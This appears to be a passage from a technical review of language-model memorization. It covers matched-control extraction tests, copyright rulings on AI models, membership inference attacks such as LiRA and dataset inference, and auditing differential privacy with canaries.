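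The false-positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls that researchers might have drawn. With 5,000 independently drawn controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate will be between 0.032% and 0.205% for 95% of sets. The rate applies to each candidate separately, so testing 100,000 non-members would produce about 100 false claims. A text that fails the test may still be memorized, since a different prompt might reveal it.

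### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued it by greedy decoding.

| Length of continuation | Members reproduced exactly | False-positive rate |
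|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With ten tokens, a researcher who tested only members would have reported that the model memorized 7.54% of the passages. The comparison with non-members supports a figure of about 5.7%, but it cannot show which matches were due to memorization.

With 50 tokens, the false-positive rate comes from the one control that the model reproduced, and that control turned out not to be a genuine non-member. Predictability can therefore explain almost none of the 0.74%.

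The short test still seems to find more memorization only because it allows many more false positives. To compare the two tests fairly, the researchers scored the passages by probability and set both tests to a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A ten-token continuation then needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token continuation needed only a probability above about 1 in 112,000.

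The second threshold is low but still evidence of memorization, because to reach it over 50 tokens, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 79% on average, which it rarely does for prose it has never trained on. The threshold for ten tokens requires about 99.5% per token. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers found memorization in 2.64% of members with 50 tokens and in 1.06% with ten, even though the model reproduced far fewer of the longer passages exactly.

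These figures rely on entries from 2024 being as predictable as older ones. The 2024 entries may be slightly less predictable, because some describe people and events that the training data barely covers. That would make the threshold too low and the estimates of memorization too high.

### Testing a single book

Copyright disputes are usually about particular works, such as one novel. The conformal test does not apply to the passages of one book, because overlapping passages share most of their text and so are not separate draws from a population. For whole books, Cooper and colleagues use a simpler comparison without a guaranteed error rate.

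They used this comparison for *The Da Vinci Code*, setting its threshold at the highest score of any window in the author's later book. Quotations in the later book can distort the comparison. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and leaving those lines in would have raised the threshold.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B show how much of each book scored above its threshold, and how much scored at least 100,000 times higher than the threshold:

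| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Above the threshold | At least 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

A fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data but had only one window above its threshold, so the test does not flag every book that a model has trained on.

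The last column shows that most of the memorized text was far from the threshold, so a somewhat different control would not have changed the result much. The percentages still need careful interpretation in a copyright case, because some of the text counted as memorized may be other writers' work. The researchers removed quotations from the later books but not from the books under test.

Because sampling could not realistically extract much of this text, Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter definition of extractable memorization. The text must pass the matched comparison, and the model must be nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. If the limit is 100,000 attempts and "nearly certain" means 95%, a window needs a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt. That standard gives the 12.3% mentioned earlier for *The Da Vinci Code*, or 18.7% if each window may contain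 up to five token edits.

The 12.3% figure assumes random sampling. Beam search can sometimes find a low-probability passage with about as much computation as 20 samples, so an attacker who controls the decoding method might extract more. Both the 68.5% and the 12.3% depend on giving the model 50 tokens of the real book before each window.

### When no good control exists

Some works have no close match to use as a control. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so researchers would have to use recent mysteries by other writers or a wide range of recent prose. This makes the result less certain, because a model trained on the other Holmes stories may predict one well even if it was not in the training data. Cooper and colleagues recommend reporting the controls and qualifying the claim accordingly. A stricter threshold also helps. They applied the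 highest of their four book thresholds to every book, which could only lower the estimates.

Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's probabilities and often do not know what was in its training data. They can still run the same prompts on texts published after the training data ended, as Ahmed and colleagues did with a novel from July 2025. One such novel can show that a prompting method itself supplies the text, but it cannot establish a low false-positive rate, because by the formula above a single control can never give a p-value below 50%.

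Researchers also need to turn off web search, because a chatbot that can look up a page may quote it without having memorized it. This possibility affected a recent case in India.

### What courts have made of such evidence

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI. Most are about copying works to train a model, which a claimant can prove without showing that the model memorized anything. Memorization matters when the claim is about a model's output or whether the model itself contains a copy.

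On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court gave the clearest ruling that reproduced text can prove memorization. In a case brought by GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, the court found that ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics and that the model contained a copy of them. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a law firm's summary of a later Indian case, ChatGPT had produced the lyrics word for word in response to ordinary prompts. That is good evidence of memorization if the prompts did not contain the lyrics and ChatGPT was not searching the web. Lemley and Cooper reported in 2026 that the decision was under appeal.

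In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also from 2025, an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because the courts applied different laws to different models and evidence.

Two federal courts in California ruled in 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that copying books to train a language model was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The *Kadrey* court stressed that the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. It also rejected their argument that the model was itself a derivative work, the legal category that includes translations and adaptations. Lemley and Cooper point out that such cases are about the copies in the training datasets, which the companies admit making. No US court had yet decided whether a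 model that has memorized a book contains a copy of it.

If a court took up that question, the answer might differ from one claimant to another. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The model produced names of characters who were not in the prompt, so it had evidently learned something about the book. But its text soon diverged from Kadrey's, and longer and shorter prompts did not bring it closer.

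The Indian case shows that poorly chosen examples can defeat a claim of memorization. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in 2024 and asked the Delhi High Court for an injunction to stop OpenAI using its articles until the trial. The court refused on 24 July 2026. Intepat reports that ANI's examples were published after the models' training data ended, which the court recorded as April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. The models could not have memorized those articles, and the court thought ChatGPT had probably retrieved them from the web. It also found that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's text.

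ANI needed examples from before the cut-off dates. The later articles could then have served as controls if web search was off. The court did not decide whether OpenAI's models had memorized any of ANI's work and left that question for trial. It held provisionally that storing the articles during training was fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law.

ANI appealed. On 15 September, two judges of the same court told OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

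The Delhi court distinguished the Munich case partly because ANI had used prompts designed to force extraction and still obtained no substantial reproduction. The type of prompt matters for judging how often ordinary users will see copied text. It matters less as evidence of memorization, because an unusual prompt can reveal stored text, provided the prompt does not supply that text.

### Is a model that has memorized a text a copy of it?

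OpenAI also blamed unusual prompts when *The New York Times* sued it in December 2023. The newspaper had shown that when GPT-4 was given the start of an article, it could continue the text for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint by arguing that a toothpick contains the day's lead article, if one measures it in the right units and translates the result into English.

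In Cowen's joke, the person measuring the toothpick supplies the whole article. The matched comparison distinguishes this from memorization. A toothpick would yield tomorrow's article as easily as last year's, but a model that has memorized last year's article cannot reproduce one that nobody has written yet.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that memorized text is in the model whether or not anyone prompts for it. They define a model as having memorized a training text if one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text from the model. They conclude that such a model is a "copy" of the text under US copyright law, but they do not say that every such copy infringes copyright.

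Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take a narrower, functional approach and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley previously represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, because it can generate nearly the whole book from a few opening words and gives the same result each time. It would not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*.

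The difficult cases are works that a model produces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model did not hold the 999 failed outputs ready-made, so Lemley and Cooper find it hard to say that it held the successful one. They compare what it stored to a set of ingredients. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law.

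The two approaches could give very different results for *The Da Vinci Code*. Cooper and Grimmelmann require a probability high enough to rule out coincidence, so their approach could count as memorized much of the 68.5% that passed the matched comparison. The functional test would probably cover less than the 12.3% that can be sampled word for word, because sampling that may take 100,000 attempts is not straightforward.

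This difference could be expensive for developers. If a model contains a copy, the developer may have infringed copyright even if nobody ever generates the text, and everyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy. Fair use or the rule that courts disregard trivial copying might still protect developers.

The functional test also has a practical weakness, because the ease of extraction depends on the method. Beam search may return a passage every time if it is the most probable continuation, even if it has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a random sample. A court would have to decide which method to consider. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the answer for a given model may change as researchers find better ways to extract text from it.

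## Can one tell whether a text was in the training data?

Most training texts cannot be extracted, so membership inference relies on weaker evidence, such as a slightly lower loss on the text than the model would have had without training on it. People use membership inference to look for copyrighted works in training data, detect contaminated benchmarks and check whether unlearning has worked.

This question can be treated as a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the model did not train on the text. The tester computes a score, such as the model's loss on the text, and rejects the null hypothesis if the score crosses a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags.

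### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to grade these tests, which they call attacks, by accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose one attack is always right about 0.1% of the people in a dataset and guesses at random about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first reliably exposes anyone.

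The simplest attack, which flags examples with a low loss, showed the same problem in practice. On a classifier of small photographs, it was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, its most confident choices, only 48% were in the training data. The attack was good only at recognizing non-members, which made up the entire 1% of images with the highest loss.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This matters most when few of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose someone tests a million web pages, of which 1,000 were in the training data. With a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would correctly flag 500 pages and wrongly flag 9,990.

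Many studies instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like accuracy, it can hide how an attack performs at low false-positive rates.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, adjusts for the predictability of each text:

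1. Train many reference models in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of the data, so that half of them train on the text.
2. Measure how well each reference model predicts the text.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the text and another to the scores of the models trained without it.
4. Measure the target model's score, s, and divide the height of the first curve at s by the height of the second.

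$$\Lambda=\frac{p\big(s\mid\mathcal N(\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})\big)}{p\big(s\mid\mathcal N(\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})\big)}$$

Here μ is each group's average and σ is its standard deviation. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the text was in the training data.

Counterfactual memorization and LiRA both compare models trained on the text with models trained without it. When the two methods use the same score, counterfactual memorization equals the difference between the groups' average scores, μ_in − μ_out. LiRA also takes into account how much the scores vary within each group, and it uses the result to judge whether one finished model was trained on the text.

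The six invented models from the earlier example are enough to show the calculation, with accuracy as the score. For the heron sentence, the averages were 0.8 with training and 0.2 without, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose a seventh model predicts 60% of the sentence's tokens correctly. Because the standard deviations are equal, the ratio simplifies to

$$\Lambda=\exp\!\left(\frac{(0.6-0.2)^2-(0.6-0.8)^2}{2\times 0.1^2}\right)=e^{6}\approx 400$$

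Suppose the same model predicts 90% of the polite closing line. The averages for that line were 0.87 and 0.83, with standard deviations of about 0.06, so the ratio is only about 1.6. An attack based only on accuracy would flag the polite line first, but LiRA gives much stronger evidence that the heron sentence was in the training data. Three models per group are far too few to estimate the spread reliably. Carlini and colleagues used 128 per group in most of their experiments.

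The table compares LiRA with the simple loss attack on two collections of photographs and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text:

| Data | Accuracy, loss attack | Accuracy, LiRA | Members found at 0.1% false positives, loss attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 50.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

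LiRA found few members in the Wikipedia text, even though the language model had gone through its training sentences 20 times. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. In large language models the two losses are usually close, which suggests that LiRA would work poorly on them.

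### Simple attacks that seemed to work

Outsiders cannot train hundreds of copies of a commercial model, so most attacks on language models adjust for a text's predictability in ways that need less compute. Some divide the model's loss on the text by the text's zlib-compressed size or subtract another model's loss. Others compare the loss with that on slightly altered versions of the text. Min-K% Prob averages over only the least probable tokens, so that predictable tokens don't affect the score. Papers on such attacks reported AUCs of about 0.8.

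Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such attacks on Pythia models. They took members from the training portion of the Pile and non-members from its test portion, so both came from the same sources and period. Except on computer code, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6.

A second version of the Wikipedia test used non-members from August 2023 or later, while the members dated from before March 2020. The AUC of the best attack on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The model and the members had not changed, so the attack was mostly detecting that the new articles covered more recent topics.

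Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *LLM Dataset Inference* by comparing two groups of Wikipedia articles that Pythia had not trained on, one older and one written after 2023. Min-K% Prob still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that the problem was widespread. They tried to separate members from non-members in eight published evaluation datasets without using the target model. On all eight, these "blind" methods did better than the best published attack.

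One of these datasets, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best attack identified 43.2% of the members. A check of whether the latest date in each text fell before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier that used only which words appeared identified 94.7%. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, which many attacks do not use, but it could not have beaten chance on new texts if the two groups had been alike.

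Another dataset used arXiv papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Vocabulary had changed even in one month, partly because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Selecting papers that contained words typical of February identified 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. The attacks may have detected some memorization, but these datasets can't be used to tell whether they did.

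Duan and colleagues suggest that their results were so weak because models train on huge datasets, usually in about one pass, and because non-members share much of their wording with the training data. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training data.

The attacks also missed near-copies of members. The researchers replaced 5% of the tokens in arXiv passages from the training data with similar tokens. At a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine non-members, the loss attack flagged only 2.5% of these altered passages. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a model has not learned what a text says.

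### Stronger attacks on language models

The failure of simple attacks could mean that the attacks were too weak or that most training texts leave too little trace. Hayes and colleagues tested this by running LiRA, with 128 reference models per attack, on language models they had trained themselves. For models that made one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It did not rise steadily with model size, as a model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC and one with a billion had an AUC of 0.553.

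Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2%, so a lack of reference models does not explain the modest results. Repeating the training data had a much larger effect. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC reached 0.80 after ten passes through the training data.

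LiRA's predictions about individual texts were unstable. For many texts that were in the training data, the chance of a correct prediction was close to one half, and the prediction could change with the order of the training data. LiRA was better at detecting texts from late in training, which fits the evidence that memorization from a single exposure fades.

Morris and colleagues found a scaling law for the simple loss attack. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of members found with the share of flagged texts that really are members. In their set-up, 0.5 means random guessing. If r is the number of 64-token training sequences per parameter, the law is

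$$F_1\approx\frac12\left(1+\frac{1.34}{1+e^{\,33.14\,(r-0.034)}}\right)$$

The equation printed in the paper has the ratio inverted and two constants swapped, but this version reproduces the paper's predictions. At 0.11 sequences per parameter, or seven tokens, the predicted score is already down to 0.55. Morris and colleagues tested the law on GPT-2 models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters:

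| Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The law is least accurate in the middle of the range, but modern models usually train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, where the predicted score is indistinguishable from 0.5.

Some attacks can still succeed where the law predicts chance performance, as LiRA did at 20 tokens per parameter, with AUCs of up to 0.70. LiRA adjusts for how predictable each text is, and Hayes and colleagues' texts were longer, averaging about 400 tokens. The law describes average texts, so the few that a model has memorized strongly may still be detectable.

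### Adding up weak signals

An author usually wants to know about a whole book or archive, not one paragraph. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only when it combines evidence from many texts. The random errors then partly cancel out. If members scored on average a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members, the AUC would be only 0.53, but with 1,000 texts in each group, the difference between the averages would be more than twice its standard error.

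Maini and colleagues test whether a set of texts was in the training data with a method they call dataset inference. An author supplies a suspect set of published texts and a private set of similar texts that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished drafts. The researchers compute 52 membership scores for each text and use half of the texts to learn how to weight the scores. They then use a t-test to check whether the weighted scores of the remaining texts differ between the two sets.

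They tried this on Pythia models and all 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts per set, the test distinguished training data from held-out data every time, at a significance threshold of 0.1. That threshold is lenient, but many of the p-values were far below it. The test never found a difference between two held-out sets. For more than half of the 20 parts, about 100 texts were enough.

However, combining results from many texts also magnifies any other difference between the two sets. If published chapters are more polished than drafts, a large enough sample will reveal that difference even if the model trained on neither. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that a suitable private set may not exist and may be impossible to create later.

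### Can a membership test prove training?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that none of these tests can prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text. A fair accusation requires knowing how often the test would flag the text if the model had not trained on it. Measuring this rate would require training many versions of the model without the text, which outsiders cannot do.

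Testing other non-members is an imperfect way to estimate the false-positive rate for a particular text. Suppose half of all training runs without that text would still give it a loss low enough for the test to flag it. The false-positive rate for that text is then 50%, even if the test never flags any other non-member.

Drafts have a further problem, because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in the text, because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

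The argument does not apply when researchers control the training. They can train models without the text to measure the false-positive rate directly, and can use an attack's success to calculate a lower bound on ε in differential privacy. For commercial models, a false-positive rate estimated from other texts is not guaranteed to be accurate. This is a serious objection when the evidence is a slightly low loss, but a much weaker one when passages score 100,000 times above the threshold, as many in *The Da Vinci Code* did.

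### Planting random text

An author can avoid the problem by preparing before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a canary, a string chosen at random from a large set of equally likely strings, for example as hidden text on a web page. Later, the author ranks all the strings in the set by the model's loss and checks whether the published one is among the k lowest. If the choice of string had no influence on the model, the false-positive rate satisfies

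$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{\text{number of possible strings}}$$

This holds for any model, because at most k strings can rank in the top k and the author chose one at random, with each string equally likely. With 1,000 possible strings and k = 10, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The author does not need to know anything about the model's training.

The canary must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. If another website copies the whole page, the canary cannot show which copy the developer used. The guarantee limits only false accusations, not missed detections, because a developer may filter out hidden text and a single exposure may leave too little trace to detect. The canary must also be added before training, so the method does not work for books and articles already in the training data.

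A watermark is similar but spreads the random choice over the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the publisher slightly favours words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text will favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that this preference is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked.

They also accept the extraction of long, unpredictable passages as proof. Unlike the other two methods, this works for text that is already public, but only if the model has memorized it strongly enough.

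### The state of the art in 2026

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The tests covered pretraining, mid-training on selected high-quality data, and post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

Researchers took non-members, texts that were not in the training data, from the same sources as that data. They discarded any text if at least 20% of its 13-word sequences appeared in the training data. They then searched for members with similar word frequencies and total length and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A blind classifier that used only the words in each text had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.52, so vocabulary alone no longer distinguished members from non-members.

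The zlib attack, one of the simplest, and an attack that learned from labelled examples both reached the best AUC, 0.68. The table shows the results by training stage. The last two columns are averages for the eight attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60.

| Stage | Zlib attack | Eight best attacks | Eight best, without curated mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
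| Mid-training | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Post-training | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Most of the difference between stages came from three sets of purpose-built mathematics problems. On one, GSM8K's school-level word problems, the eight best attacks averaged 0.88. Mathematics from ordinary web pages was much harder to detect, at 0.57. The number of copies does not explain the difference, because the web pages in the test each appeared nine times in the training data and still scored only 0.62.

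The pattern also appeared in OLMo 3, a newer family of models. On GSM8K, the zlib attack had an AUC of 0.98 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.00 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Detection can therefore work very well on some kinds of data, though it works poorly on most web text.

Shi and colleagues also compared the same non-members with randomly chosen members instead of matched ones. AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On web mathematics, the loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29 while the zlib attack's fell by 0.31, so a poorly matched test can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

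Even the matched results may be somewhat too high. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared few seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC of Min-K% Prob on medical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.79. Such texts are unusual, so a model predicts them less well. *OLMo-Detect* filters its non-members in a similar way, and neither its word-frequency matching nor its blind classifier accounts for whole phrases. Running the same attacks on a model trained on neither group would show how much of the signal comes from this filter.

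## How are privacy guarantees audited?

Membership inference measures how much a finished model reveals about its training data. A developer can limit this in advance by choosing a training algorithm whose result depends very little on any single example. Differential privacy, the standard definition of such a limit, gives an upper bound on what any attacker can learn. An auditor runs real attacks to get a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the guarantee is wrong because of a mistake in the proof or a bug in the code.

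### What the guarantee means

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra example. Training is random, so an algorithm A can produce many different models from either dataset. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

With ε = 2, adding or removing one example can make any outcome at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, apart from the δ term, which allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published one random example out of n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/n, so δ should be much smaller than 1/n.

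The definition limits memorization because S can stand for any behaviour of the model. With ε = 2, for instance, training on the only example that contains a seven-digit phone number can raise the model's chance of producing that number from one in ten million to at most 7.4 in ten million, plus δ.

The same inequality limits counterfactual memorization. If the score M runs from 0 to 1, then

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)\ \le\ (e^{\varepsilon}-1)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{without }x}[M]+\delta$$

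In the earlier example, models that had not trained on the heron sentence predicted 20% of its tokens. With ε = 0.1, the sentence's memorization score could be at most about 0.02, while ε = 2 would allow its actual score of 0.6. An ε of 2 therefore protects an unguessable secret well, but does little for a sentence that a model can already partly predict.

### Clipped gradients and added noise

In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for each batch of examples, which is the change in the parameters that would lower the loss fastest. One odd example can have a very large gradient and move the model a long way. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) prevents this. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, describe each step as follows:

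1. Select each training example for the batch with a small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of each selected example separately.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit c to length c. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σc to every parameter's total.
5. Update the model with the noisy total.

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides that contribution. The model can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of examples, because their gradients add up. By one common measure, the total privacy loss is roughly proportional to the number of training steps times q²/σ², where q is the fraction of examples sampled at each step and σ is the noise level. Doubling the steps therefore doubles the loss, and doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter.

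### From an attack to a lower bound

To audit the guarantee for an example x, let S be the set of models for which an attack concludes that x was in the training data. The probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) if x was in the data, and its false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not. The definition then gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

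If an attack has a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. A developer's claim that ε = 2 would therefore be false, because an attack on a model with ε = 2 could have a true-positive rate of at most about 7.4% at that false-positive rate.

The auditor can only estimate the two rates, by training many models with x and many without it. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual precaution of putting a confidence interval around each rate and using the end that gives the smaller ε. Suppose the attack flags 200 of 1,000 models trained with x and 10 of 1,000 trained without it. With 95% intervals, the true-positive rate is at least 17.6% and the false-positive rate is at most 1.8%, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least 2.3. With 100 models on each side and the same percentages, the bound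 falls to 0.8.

A low result does not show that a model is private, since a better attack might have given a higher one.

### Canaries and exposure

Differential privacy has to hold for every possible example, so an auditor can plant canaries that are easy to detect. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced canaries in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), together with a measure called exposure. It expresses in bits how close the planted secret comes to having the lowest loss in the set R of possible secrets:

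$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank of the planted secret})$$

With a million possible secrets, the exposure is about 20 bits if the planted secret ranks first and 1 bit if it ranks in the middle. If the model never trained on the secret, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. If the model trained on it with differential privacy, the chance is at most e^ε · 2⁻ᵏ + δ. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an exposure of 10 bits or more should occur in fewer than 1% of training runs.

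### Auditing in one training run

Steinke and colleagues showed how to get a valid lower bound from one training run instead of hundreds by using many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and scores every canary, for example by its loss. The auditor then guesses that the canaries with the best scores were included and those with the worst were left out, and makes no guess about the rest.

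If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is correct with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

If a fair coin flip decides whether each canary is included in training, an auditor can guess correctly whether a given canary was included with probability at most 88% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4. The guesses are not independent, because all the canaries affect the same model. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor is still no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently correct with this maximum probability. If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6.

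On an image classifier with a guaranteed ε of 4, the method gave a lower bound of 1.8. This audit was white-box, meaning the auditor sees every update during training. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the finished model or its outputs.

In the one-run method, the number of guesses limits the lower bound on ε that the auditor can establish. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 show only that ε is at least 2.99, at 99% confidence and with δ = 10⁻⁵. Guessing more often raises this limit, but the auditor then has to guess about less certain cases. The bound is also loose for algorithms that add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, as DP-SGD does, because the proof allows for the worst possible algorithm. Xiang and colleagues report closing this gap for several basic private algorithms by taking into account that the released guesses are the most extreme of a sorted list.

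Canaries can also interfere with one another. If one of two similar canaries is in the training data, the model may do well on both, just as near-duplicates hide the effect of removing a single text. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) designed canaries to be as dissimilar as possible in the model's internal representation. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the auditor then detected 31% of the included canaries, up from 11%. Audits that use many runs still give stronger results.

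### Catching mistakes in the code

In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) obtained much tighter one-run bounds by keeping each canary's numerical score instead of turning it into a yes-or-no guess. At every step, they measured how far the noisy update pointed in the canary's direction, and combined these measurements over the whole run. The scores form two bell curves, one around zero for excluded canaries and one around a higher value for included canaries. In their main set-up, the curves' centres are about 4.1 apart and each curve has a standard deviation of about 2.6. They calculated the lower bound on ε from the overlap between the curves, with less overlap giving a higher bound.

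They also introduced three errors into the code of an image classifier with a claimed ε of 8. The table compares their lower bounds with those of two earlier one-run methods:

| Code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
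| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Examples sampled twice as often as assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

A bound above 8 reveals an error. The newest method found all three errors, the method of Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues found two, and the original found none. An audit result can therefore be consistent with the claimed ε even when the code has a serious bug. The newest method is less general because it assumes bell-shaped scores. Its canaries are also artificial gradients that no real training example would produce, so it tests the code rather than what a user could learn from the model.

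### Audits of finished models

Audits that use only the finished model give much lower results. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly adjusted the pixels of 1,000 canary images so that a model's loss on them would be low if it had trained on them and high otherwise. On a classifier with a guaranteed ε of 8, these canaries gave a lower bound on ε of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for ordinary images. When the guaranteed ε was 1, the bound was zero.

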